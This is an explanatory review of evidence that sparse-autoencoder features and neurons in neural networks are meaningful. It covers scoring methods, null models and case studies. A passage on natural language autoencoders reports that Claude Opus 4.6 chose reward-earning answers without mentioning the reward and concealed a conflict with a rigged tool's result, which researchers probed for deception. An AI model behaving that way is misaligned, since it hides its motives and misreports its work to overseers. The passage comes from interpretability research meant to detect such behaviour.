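# Evidence that features extracted from neural networks are meaningful: scores and case studies

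## What is an extracted feature, and what could "meaningful" mean?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal computations. A network passes an input, such as a sentence, through a series of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers called its activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, that list holds 2,304 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). Programmers don't assign meanings to these numbers. Whatever they represent develops during training, which improves the network's outputs by adjusting its weights, the constants that determine how one layer's numbers produce the next layer's.

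Since 2023, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have been a popular tool for reading activations. An SAE is a small extra network that rebuilds each activation from a few parts chosen out of thousands. Researchers usually call these parts features, and have reported features that stand for Arabic script, DNA sequences or the Golden Gate Bridge. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 SAE studies, warns that a feature can be useful for controlling a network even when the account of what it does there is wrong. A "meaningful" feature could therefore be one that is useful for control or one whose role is correctly described, among other things, and each claim needs different evidence.

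### Neurons, directions and superposition

Most work on features starts from the view that the single neuron, one entry in a layer's activation, is the wrong unit to study, though some researchers still defend it. Some neurons have a clear function, such as the curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1. Others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

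The usual alternative is a direction. An activation of *n* numbers is a point in a space of *n* dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent properties of the input as directions, and an activation is roughly their weighted sum. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write this as

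$$f(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M$$

where $f(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, each $a_i$ is a direction, and $z_i(x)$ is the amount of it present. For a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, the amounts for tennis, for Nadal and for a championship match would be above zero, and nearly all the others would be zero.

The linear representation hypothesis is false if it is meant to cover every property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists the counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week around a circle. If the hypothesis is meant to cover only some properties, it has a great deal of support but can't be refuted, because its defenders can always say that a failed case isn't one of those properties. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the model, layer,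 property and dataset for every such claim. The choice of property alone can determine the result. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, simple linear classifiers told black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but told "my stone" from "your stone" with 99% accuracy.

If directions carry the meaning, a layer can hold more properties than it has neurons, which is called superposition. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in tiny networks that had to store five properties in two dimensions. When all five properties were often present at once, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90%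 of the time, the network kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Storing properties this way causes interference. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a property present at strength 1 produces a reading of 0.31 along each neighbouring direction, where the reading should be 0. A threshold can remove an error of that size. But when two properties that are not neighbours are present together, the reading is 0.62 for the absent property between them and only 0.19 for each of the two that are present. This kind of storage therefore works if such collisions are rare.

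Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear how far their toy results applied to real networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) treats strong superposition as the more relevant regime for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive contexts, each followed by a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.82 if the neuron fires in only one context and about 0.69 if it fires in two. Ordinary language-model training would therefore favour the neuron that fires in two contexts, even without superposition.

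### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

An SAE tries to recover the directions from activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list $z$ of $m$ numbers, with $m$ usually much larger than $n$, and its decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

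$W_{enc}$ is a table of weights, the $b$ terms are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each of the $m$ units is a latent. The vector $d_j$ is the decoder vector of latent $j$, the direction it adds to the rebuilt activation when it is active, and the full set of latents is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small, on average over many activations:

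$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_m)$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes latent activity, which pushes most latents to zero on any one input, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Many newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the *K* largest latents. Decoder vectors normally have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the vectors to match. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues mainly used 4,096 latents. A common size for Gemma 2 2B is 73,728 latents.

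Take a layer with three neurons, an SAE with five latents, offsets of zero and $\lambda = 0.1$. The activation is $x = (2.1,\ 0.9,\ 1.0)$, and the encoder returns $z = (0,\ 2,\ 0,\ 1.5,\ 0)$. Two latents are active, with decoder vectors $d_2 = (1,\ 0,\ 0)$ and $d_4 = (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$. Then

$$\hat{x} = 2\,(1,\ 0,\ 0) + 1.5\,(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8) = (2.0,\ 0.9,\ 1.2)$$

The squared error is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, the penalty is 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35, and the loss is 0.40.

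Suppose that latent 2 tends to be active on text about tennis and latent 4 on text about finals, and that $x$ came from the Wimbledon headline. Another dictionary might have one latent for tennis finals, with decoder vector (0.8, 0.36, 0.48). At strength 2.5 it gives the same $\hat{x}$ with a penalty of only 0.25, so the merged latent has a lower loss on this input. Separate latents give a lower loss overall only if the data also contain enough tennis without finals and finals without tennis. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove that only one efficient dictionary exists under idealised conditions, including sufficiently varied inputs, but the loss itself has no term for whether a latent matches a concept such as tennis or for what the network does next.

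The standard measure of reconstruction is explained variance:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the mean. If the average squared error were 0.05 and the average squared distance of activations from their mean were 0.50, explained variance would be 0.90. The two rival dictionaries would contribute the same error to this score on the headline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from known directions and found that three of four leading SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of those directions. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary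 has found the right parts.

### Five claims in one word

The word "feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered defining it as any function of the input, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". They also considered limiting it to properties that humans understand, but that would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein-folding network had found before any chemist. They leaned towards properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular. It is safer to call the unit a "latent", which doesn't imply that it represents anything, and to keep "feature" for a latent or direction that somebody claims represents something. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a concept as a characteristic that an input may or may not have and that ordinary language can describe.

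The weakest claim is that a feature is *describable*: some sentence lets a person predict, on new text, when the latent will be active.

A *matched* feature corresponds to a concept people already use, such as sarcasm or the past tense. A feature can be easy to describe without being matched, like the latent Bricken and colleagues found for the word "the" in mathematical writing. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also allows for units whose set of activating inputs has no name in human vocabulary. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), who work on image models, complain in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that most evaluations rely on proxy measures or on looking at examples and never measure the match itself.

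A *recurrent* feature reappears when someone repeats the training from a different seed (the number that fixes the random starting point) or trains another network. Recurrence makes a feature less likely to be an accident of one run but, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, doesn't make it meaningful, since two runs can produce the same artefact.

"Meaningful" could also mean that the network *uses* the feature. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it, because an activation can contain information that affects nothing downstream. For example, a latent may predict whether a film review is favourable, and adding its direction may even make a model write favourable reviews. The model's own classification of a review could still depend on something else.

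Finally, a feature may be *learned*, meaning that it came from the network's training and not merely from the data. Activations reflect both training and data. The word "nature" enters a language model as the same vector every time, so an SAE can find a consistent pattern even in a network with shuffled weights. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their small model and trained an SAE on its activations, they found many latents for single tokens, including "nature".

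A feature can be meaningful in some senses but not in others. Suppose a network classifies restaurant reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and one of its latents is active on the word "waiter". This latent is easy to describe, matches an everyday concept and appears in every training run. But switching it off changes none of the classifications, and the same latent appears when the weights are scrambled, so the network didn't learn it and doesn't use it. Another latent is active on reviews in which readers can find no common thread, and a second training run does not reproduce it. Yet switching it off reverses one classification in ten, and the scrambled network has no similar latent, so the network did learn this one and does use it. Someone browsing the contents of a dataset would choose the first latent, while someone who wants to know why the network classified a review as unfavourable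 needs the second.

### Judgement, numbers and null models

Evidence for any of these claims is qualitative when it rests on a reader's judgement of particular examples, and quantitative when a fixed rule turns observations into a number that others could recompute. Most serious studies use both kinds. For example, Bricken and colleagues read the texts that activated their Arabic-script latent and also computed a correlation of 0.74 between the latent and an automatic test for Arabic characters.

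Most hypotheses about features begin with reading examples, which can also reveal things that no one thought to measure. But selected examples can mislead, because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single concept when viewed only through the inputs that activate them most. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt (2020) argued that reliance on intuition and single examples had already led the field to illusory progress, and called for falsifiable hypotheses. In the scheme of Lamsiyah and colleagues, a label backed only by selected activating examples is weak evidence. The evidence is moderate if the label predicts activity on unseen activating and non-activating examples, and stronger if the label holds for near misses and distinguishes the latent from similar ones.

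Scores can mislead in other ways. They may measure the wrong thing: a classifier's ability to predict a property from an activation, for example, doesn't show that the network computes that property. Scores also have no natural zero, so they are hard to interpret without a baseline. Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of some SAEs at random values during training, then scored how well text descriptions fitted the latents. These SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

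A null model provides a baseline by removing the structure under test and keeping everything else the same, including the method of analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a neuroscience experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" brain regions using the standard analysis. Such controls are easy to run on neural networks. If training made no difference to the score, a trained network would outscore all of 20 randomised copies of itself with a probability of 1 in 21, just under the usual 5% threshold.

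No one null model serves for every claim, because each claim concerns a different structure.

| Claim | A suitable null model | What a tie would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Describable | The same descriptions, dealt out to the wrong latents | The descriptions are too vague to single out their latents |
| Matched | Concept labels shuffled among the inputs, then a fresh search for the best latent | With so many latents, one was bound to fit |
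| Recurrent | Random pairs of latents that are active equally often | Common latents overlap anyway |
| Used | A change of the same size in a random direction | Any disturbance that large would alter the output |
| Learned | The same analysis on a network with random weights | The data and the network's design are enough to produce the score |

A tie counts against only the claim in its own row. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that descriptions of latents from randomised language models often scored about as well as descriptions of latents from trained ones. They suggest that text may already be a sparse mixture of many elements, which a random network largely preserves. If so, the descriptions are accurate, but they describe the text rather than the network.

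## What can a close study of one feature establish?

A case study examines a single latent or neuron. It usually begins with the inputs that activate the unit most strongly, because these suggest a hypothesis about what it represents. Careful researchers then read examples from the whole range of activity and count false positives (activity without the concept) and misses (the concept without activity). They also test the hypothesis by writing inputs that closely resemble the concept but aren't examples of it. Finally, they switch the unit off or turn it up to see how the network's output changes.

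### The Arabic-script latent

Bricken and colleagues applied most of this procedure to a latent in their small language model. The latent activated on text in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which all use the Arabic script, so they hypothesized that it responded to the script rather than to a particular language.

To count false positives, they needed a test for the concept that did not depend on the latent. Scripts make this easy, because each has its own blocks of characters in Unicode, the standard character set. They gave each piece of text $s$ the score

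$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

which is positive when the text is more probable in Arabic script than in the data as a whole. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, about 620 times its share of the data. The figure depended heavily on strength. Where the latent was barely active, only 25% of the tokens were Arabic script, and where its activity was above 5, 98% were.

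The mixed results at low activity matter less than the results at high activity, because in a one-layer network a latent's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activity. At an activity of 0.5, the latent has about a tenth of the influence it has at 5. Bricken and colleagues accept that weak activity may still reflect some unrelated meanings.

A latent can have few false positives and still miss many tokens. Suppose that 1,300 of a million tokens are Arabic script, and that a latent is active on 1,000 tokens, 810 of them Arabic. It misses 490 Arabic tokens, or 38%. In random examples for their Arabic-script latent, Bricken and colleagues found five misses on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another latent specific to Arabic script was active in exactly those places. Some Arabic characters take up two tokens, and the main latent is typically active only on the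 second, while a different latent responds to the first. "Arabic script" is therefore a good label for what activates the main latent, but several latents together represent the script.

The correlation of 0.74 between the latent and the automatic test reflects both kinds of error, as well as the quality of the test. A latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, had a correlation of only 0.38 with its own test. Bricken and colleagues mostly blame the test, because it also accepted hexadecimal strings, which had a separate latent in the dictionary. For a DNA latent, the correlation was 0.8, and they read a sample of the disagreements. In all but two, the latent was active on real DNA that the test had rejected, such as "TGG AGT", where the space broke the test's rule. Reading the disagreements is therefore necessary to tell whether a low correlation comes from the latent or the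 test.

The evidence so far concerns only what activates the latent. An SAE's training doesn't use the network's output, so training can't have built in a sensible effect on that output. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic latent to zero, the network became worse at predicting Arabic tokens and improved only on punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. When they gave the network the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value, the network generated text that matched the label.

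The neuron with the most similar activity to the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages, which suggests that the SAE had not just copied a neuron. A second network, trained from another seed, had a latent whose activity correlated with this one's at 0.91, so the latent was probably not an accident of one training run. For this network, the evidence that the latent is describable, matches a known concept and affects the output is about as strong as a case study can provide.

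### The Golden Gate Bridge and other concepts without a simple test

Most concepts, unlike scripts, can't be identified by a Unicode block. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, when they trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Their largest dictionary had 33,554,432 latents, one of which became famous as the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The text that activated it most strongly consisted essentially of references to the bridge. Weaker activations came from text about similar bridges, tourist attractions and other monuments.

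Templeton and colleagues had no formula for identifying examples about the Golden Gate Bridge, so they had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well roughly 1,000 examples fitted that description. It rated the examples that strongly activated the latent as highly consistent with the description, and the fit became looser as activity weakened. Weak activity might reflect low confidence that the bridge is relevant, a latent that also covers related ideas, interference, or faults in the SAE. The researchers don't choose among these explanations, so the label is most reliable when the latent is strongly active.

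Misses were harder to count, because counting them requires an unbiased sample of text about the bridge. As a basic check, the researchers tested the latent on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. In every language, the Golden Gate latent had the highest average activity of any latent. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. These results rule out the possibility that the latent only detects an English phrase.

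The same paper has good examples of near-miss inputs. One latent was active on a misspelt variable name in a Python program, so it could have been a detector for Python, for spelling mistakes or for spelling mistakes in code. The researchers found that it was also active on similar bugs in two other programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. It was active again on code that divided by zero, which contains no spelling mistake, so they settled on "errors in code". To test another latent that seemed to represent addition, they defined a function called "bar" in two ways. The latent was active on the name when the function added numbers but not when it multiplied them, so the name alone couldn't explain the activity.

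Even a latent that passes these tests may produce false positives. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the code-error latent is active on many things that are not code errors, so a safety system that shut down an AI whenever the latent was active would raise too many false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss some real errors. The researchers had shown that the latent responds to many kinds of error, but not that it responds only to errors.

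Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate latent at ten times its highest observed value, and Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is evidence that the latent can change the output in a way that fits its label. But the network never reaches such values on ordinary text, so this can't show how much the latent normally contributes. Switching off the Arabic latent on text where it was already active gives better evidence of a latent's normal contribution, though only ablating many latents could show how often they matter.

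### How a convincing pattern can mislead

Both teams acknowledged that the features in these studies were not typical. Bricken and colleagues called theirs cherry-picked, because they needed concepts that a simple test could detect, and Templeton and colleagues selected theirs for straightforward interpretations. A few striking examples are weaker evidence when the dictionary is larger. About 65% of the latents in the largest Claude dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves nearly 12 million others. If only one in 10,000 of those had a clear meaning, the researchers would still have had more than 1,100 to choose from.

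Bricken and colleagues divided the range of activity into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them, to avoid judging units by their strongest examples alone. One author then scored 412 intervals from 162 units on a scale up to 14, without knowing which units were neurons and which were latents. The median score was 12 for intervals from latents and 0 for intervals from neurons. A score of 0 meant that he could form no hypothesis. Stronger intervals fitted the hypotheses better than weaker ones, so studying only the top examples would also have made the latents look more interpretable than they were.

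The choice of data can also create a pattern. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neuron 221, one of the 768 numbers that the final layer of a Google language model uses to represent a sentence. On questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated the neuron asked about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. A researcher using only one of these datasets would have found a clear concept, but which concept would have depended on the dataset.

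To find out how common this was, two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or a random selection. The top examples came from either neurons or random directions in the same 768-dimensional space.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
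| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns in the top examples were real, since random sentences produced far fewer patterns. But random directions produced as many patterns as neurons did, so finding a pattern was not evidence that a neuron was a special unit. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the study's four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to annotator error but mainly to geometry. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be close together and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, and the furthest sentences in one region can have a different topic from the furthest in another. Some patterns did hold across datasets. In the novels, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased for 27% of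 the word–neuron pairs tested, and 7.4% of pairs showed such a trend in both the novels and a set of Wikipedia passages.

The study examined neurons and arbitrary directions, not SAE latents, so its percentages don't apply to SAE dictionaries. Researchers studying SAE latents can still use its two remedies, which are testing the hypothesis on several datasets and repeating the same reading exercise on random directions.

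### Neurons that looked meaningless

Researchers doing a case study can also miss meaning that is there. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the famous examples of tangled neurons. He co-authored the 2020 paper *Zoom In*, which helped make those examples famous.

One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The new interpretation is that it detects V shapes, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on Cammarata's essay. Researchers used to study such neurons by having an algorithm adjust an image until it activated the neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1 had learned from many photographs of cats and dogs, and the algorithm tended to add whiskers and fur whether or not they were needed to activate the neuron.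 Cammarata's team kept the algorithm closer to the way real images activate the network. They also found that round things, such as balls and wheels, push the neuron's value lowest.

People can find something in common between almost any two objects if they try, so it means little that a cat's face and a car's front could both count as V-shaped. In the BERT study, at least one annotator saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 sets of random sentences. Flames and V-shaped jets of water from fireboats also activate the neuron, which is better evidence for the new reading because someone who believed in a cat-and-car neuron would not have predicted it.

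The second example is a circuit in which a car detector feeds into what looked like a group of dog neurons. The original interpretation was superposition, meaning that the network stored "car" among unrelated units and later layers could recover it. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads out the combination. He reports that his team traced the signals, cut connections, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. Detecting such objects is useful for recognising both dogs and cars.

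A neuron in a language model can seem to have unrelated functions when researchers look only at the text before a token. Cammarata describes one that is active on text about the Titanic and also on text that seemed unrelated. In many of the puzzling cases, the next word was "boat", which his tool missed because it examined only the preceding text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give a similar example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes "John" a more likely next word. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention John. By examining outputs in this way, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

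Other neurons make sense only if you know how they changed during training. Cammarata reports one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron could easily think this mixture was arbitrary.

These cases weaken the inference that a neuron has no pattern because no one can see one, but they do not show that every tangled neuron was misread. Cammarata himself attributes much of the disorder in InceptionV1's last layers to the network's design. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with a more modern design, he finds 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. When he retrained the original design, the deep layers came out messy again.

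### Checking a reading by other means

Testing a reading with a method that has different weaknesses helps protect against both kinds of error. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this in a series of case studies at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder consists of two adapted copies of the language model under study. One copy turns an activation into a few short passages of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, as it does for an SAE, but the autoencoder uses text instead of latents. The text describes the whole activation at one token rather than a single feature.

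Outside checks are essential because the training doesn't reward sentences for being true. The texts often include false details about the input, such as quotations that don't appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that statements repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true.

In the first case, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". The text for the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, as if the model had chosen its rhyme in advance. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout that text, rebuilt activations from the old and new versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation at the line break.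 When the difference was added with enough strength, the lines stopped ending in "rabbit" and most often ended in "mouse" or "house". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled. The added direction might also have promoted the word "mouse" without changing any plan.

Another case avoids that objection. The researchers told the model that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for an odd one. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They edited the text for one activation, changing "reward" to "penalty", and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. Odd answers became more common, and steering with a random direction had less effect. The edit did not name the answer it produced, so this is better evidence that the text had captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour depends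 on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The most convincing check came from the model's training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The texts referred to Russian even at tokens before "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, references to the coming language appeared well before the switch. The researchers suspected faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found such data. They could easily have found nothing, and the discovery did not depend on trusting the tool. This makes the explanation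 very plausible, although only retraining without the faulty data would prove that the data caused the switching.

Outside methods sometimes confirm only part of a reading. In one test, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the texts, the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool. Some of the texts also referred to deception. The researchers then built an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly SAE features influence a particular output. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the original problem, and they influenced its answer more than the tool's 492 did. The graph supports the texts' account of the arithmetic but doesn't settle whether the model was being deceptive. The references to deception appeared only at the wrongly reported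 result, not earlier, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

### From one case to a whole dictionary

One sound case study can show that a kind of feature exists. The Arabic latent showed that SAEs can find units that correspond to a concept, have an effect that fits it and differ from every neuron. A case study can also establish that a particular network uses a certain mechanism on a particular input, such as working out an answer in advance and then using it. It can't establish how common such features or mechanisms are. The car-and-dog circuit was the only one of its kind in *Zoom In*, and Cammarata says he never saw another, but it helped persuade much of the field that networks routinely store concepts this way.

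Random sampling does allow a conclusion about prevalence. Suppose that a share $p$ of a dictionary's features is unclear, and that a researcher draws 20 features at random. The probability that all 20 are clear is $(1-p)^{20}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139$$

If 20 features drawn at random are all clear, the 95% upper limit on the share of unclear features in the dictionary is 13.9%, because a higher share would produce 20 clear features in a row less than 5% of the time. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, that limit is 570 unclear latents. If one of the 20 is unclear, the limit rises to about 22%. Lowering it to 1% would take 299 clear features in a row. A single clear feature drawn at random gives a limit of 95%, and a feature chosen because it was clear gives no limit.

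This calculation assumes that the reader never mistakes an unclear feature for a clear one. In the BERT study, both annotators saw a pattern in the top sentences for 27 of 33 random directions. If a reader approved unclear features at that rate, 20 approvals out of 20 would be compatible with more than three quarters of the dictionary being unclear. Even a clear feature would not prove that the autoencoder found it through training, because partly random autoencoders also produce readable features.

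Even a good sample describes only the network it came from. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. He warns that the figure depends on the thresholds he sets, and that the sets he has examined more closely are fairly small. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai points out that the paper's sparsity figures come from a single model, in which keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. When the reply applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but more neurons in total,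 about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Even if every neuron were readable, a full explanation of one prediction would therefore involve many more neurons in a large model than in a small one.

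## How are descriptions of features scored, and what does a high score show?

A dictionary can hold millions of latents, too many for people to describe by hand. Researchers therefore ask one language model to describe each latent from text that activates it, and another to predict from the description where the latent will be active. The auto-interpretability score measures how good those predictions are. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced the method. GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 and scored its own descriptions. Over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly and that people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4.

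### How the tests work

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a cheaper version for SAEs that would describe a million latents for about $200. They recorded each latent's activity over 10 million tokens of text. For each latent, they gave Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, 40 passages of 32 tokens that activated it, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. One latent was active in passages such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Llama described it as responding to prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.

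Scoring descriptions costs more than generating them, and it can be done in several ways. A blog post by the research group EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the description is only "the word 'stop'", and the test passage is "please don't stop at the bus stop".

In *simulation*, the method of Bills and colleagues, the scoring model predicts the latent's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true strengths. If the true strength is 5 on the first "stop" and 0 elsewhere, and the model predicts 5 on both, the correlation is 0.65 (counting each word as one token). In *detection*, the model predicts only whether the passage activates the latent anywhere. It would correctly answer yes here, so its mistake about the bus stop would not lower the score. In *fuzzing*, the model is given a passage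 with certain tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens activate the latent. If the second "stop" were marked, this description would lead the model to accept a wrong mark.

Detection tests whether a description identifies the right kind of passage, while fuzzing tests whether it identifies the right tokens. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both, because a description that names the tokens but not their context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. With Llama as the scorer, they estimated that scoring 100,000 latents would cost $588 with detection, $676 with fuzzing and at least $3,600 with simulation.

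In *input generation*, a language model writes new passages that fit the description, and researchers run them through the network to see whether the latent is active. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) includes a test of this kind called clarity, which uses 50 positive examples and 50 random ones. The result depends on the network's actual activity, not on a judge's prediction of it. But the test can't show whether the latent is also active on text that the description doesn't cover. If a latent is active on "stop" after either "don't" or "won't", the description "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" would still get full marks, because all the passages written to fit it would activate the latent.

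Simulation has the opposite bias because researchers have traditionally run it on passages that activate the latent. In those passages, "stop" nearly always follows "don't" or "won't", so the description "the word 'stop'" leads to few mistakes, but it would lead to many on ordinary text. A description can therefore score well on either test alone and still be wrong in a predictable way.

To see whether the scores agree with human judgement, Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted passages on which the latents were active. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Descriptions with higher scores therefore tend to be ones that people rate as better, but when two particular descriptions are compared, the one people prefer will often have the lower score.

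### Why a score of 0.90 can mean that 99% of predictions are false

Most latents are rarely active, but a typical test contains many active examples. Suppose a description leads the scorer to recognise 90% of the texts that activate the latent (90% sensitivity) and reject 90% of the texts that don't (90% specificity). On a test with equal numbers of both, the score is 0.90. In a set of 100,000 ordinary texts, of which 0.1% activate the latent, the scorer would correctly pick out 90 texts and wrongly pick out 9,990.

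| | Latent active | Latent inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted active | 90 | 9,990 | 10,080 |
| Predicted inactive | 10 | 89,910 | 89,920 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,080 predicted firings are real, or 0.9%. In general, if $p$ is the share of texts that activate the latent,

$$\text{share of predictions that are real} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

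Paulo and colleagues estimate that SAE latents are active in an even smaller share of passages, below 0.01%. At 0.01%, fewer than one in a thousand predicted firings would be correct.

In the example, the specificity would have to be 99.91% for half of the predicted firings to be real. The usual tests use too few passages to measure a specificity that high. When Paulo and colleagues compared ways of writing descriptions, they scored each latent on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. Even if the scorer correctly rejected all 100 non-activating passages, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate would be about 3%, and at that rate only 3% of predicted firings would be real.

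The mix of passages also changes what counts as a good score. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) tests each description on 14 passages: ten random ones, two of those that activate the latent most strongly, and two sampled with a preference for high activation. If none of the random passages activates the latent, a scorer that always answers "no" is right on ten of the 14 and gets 0.71.

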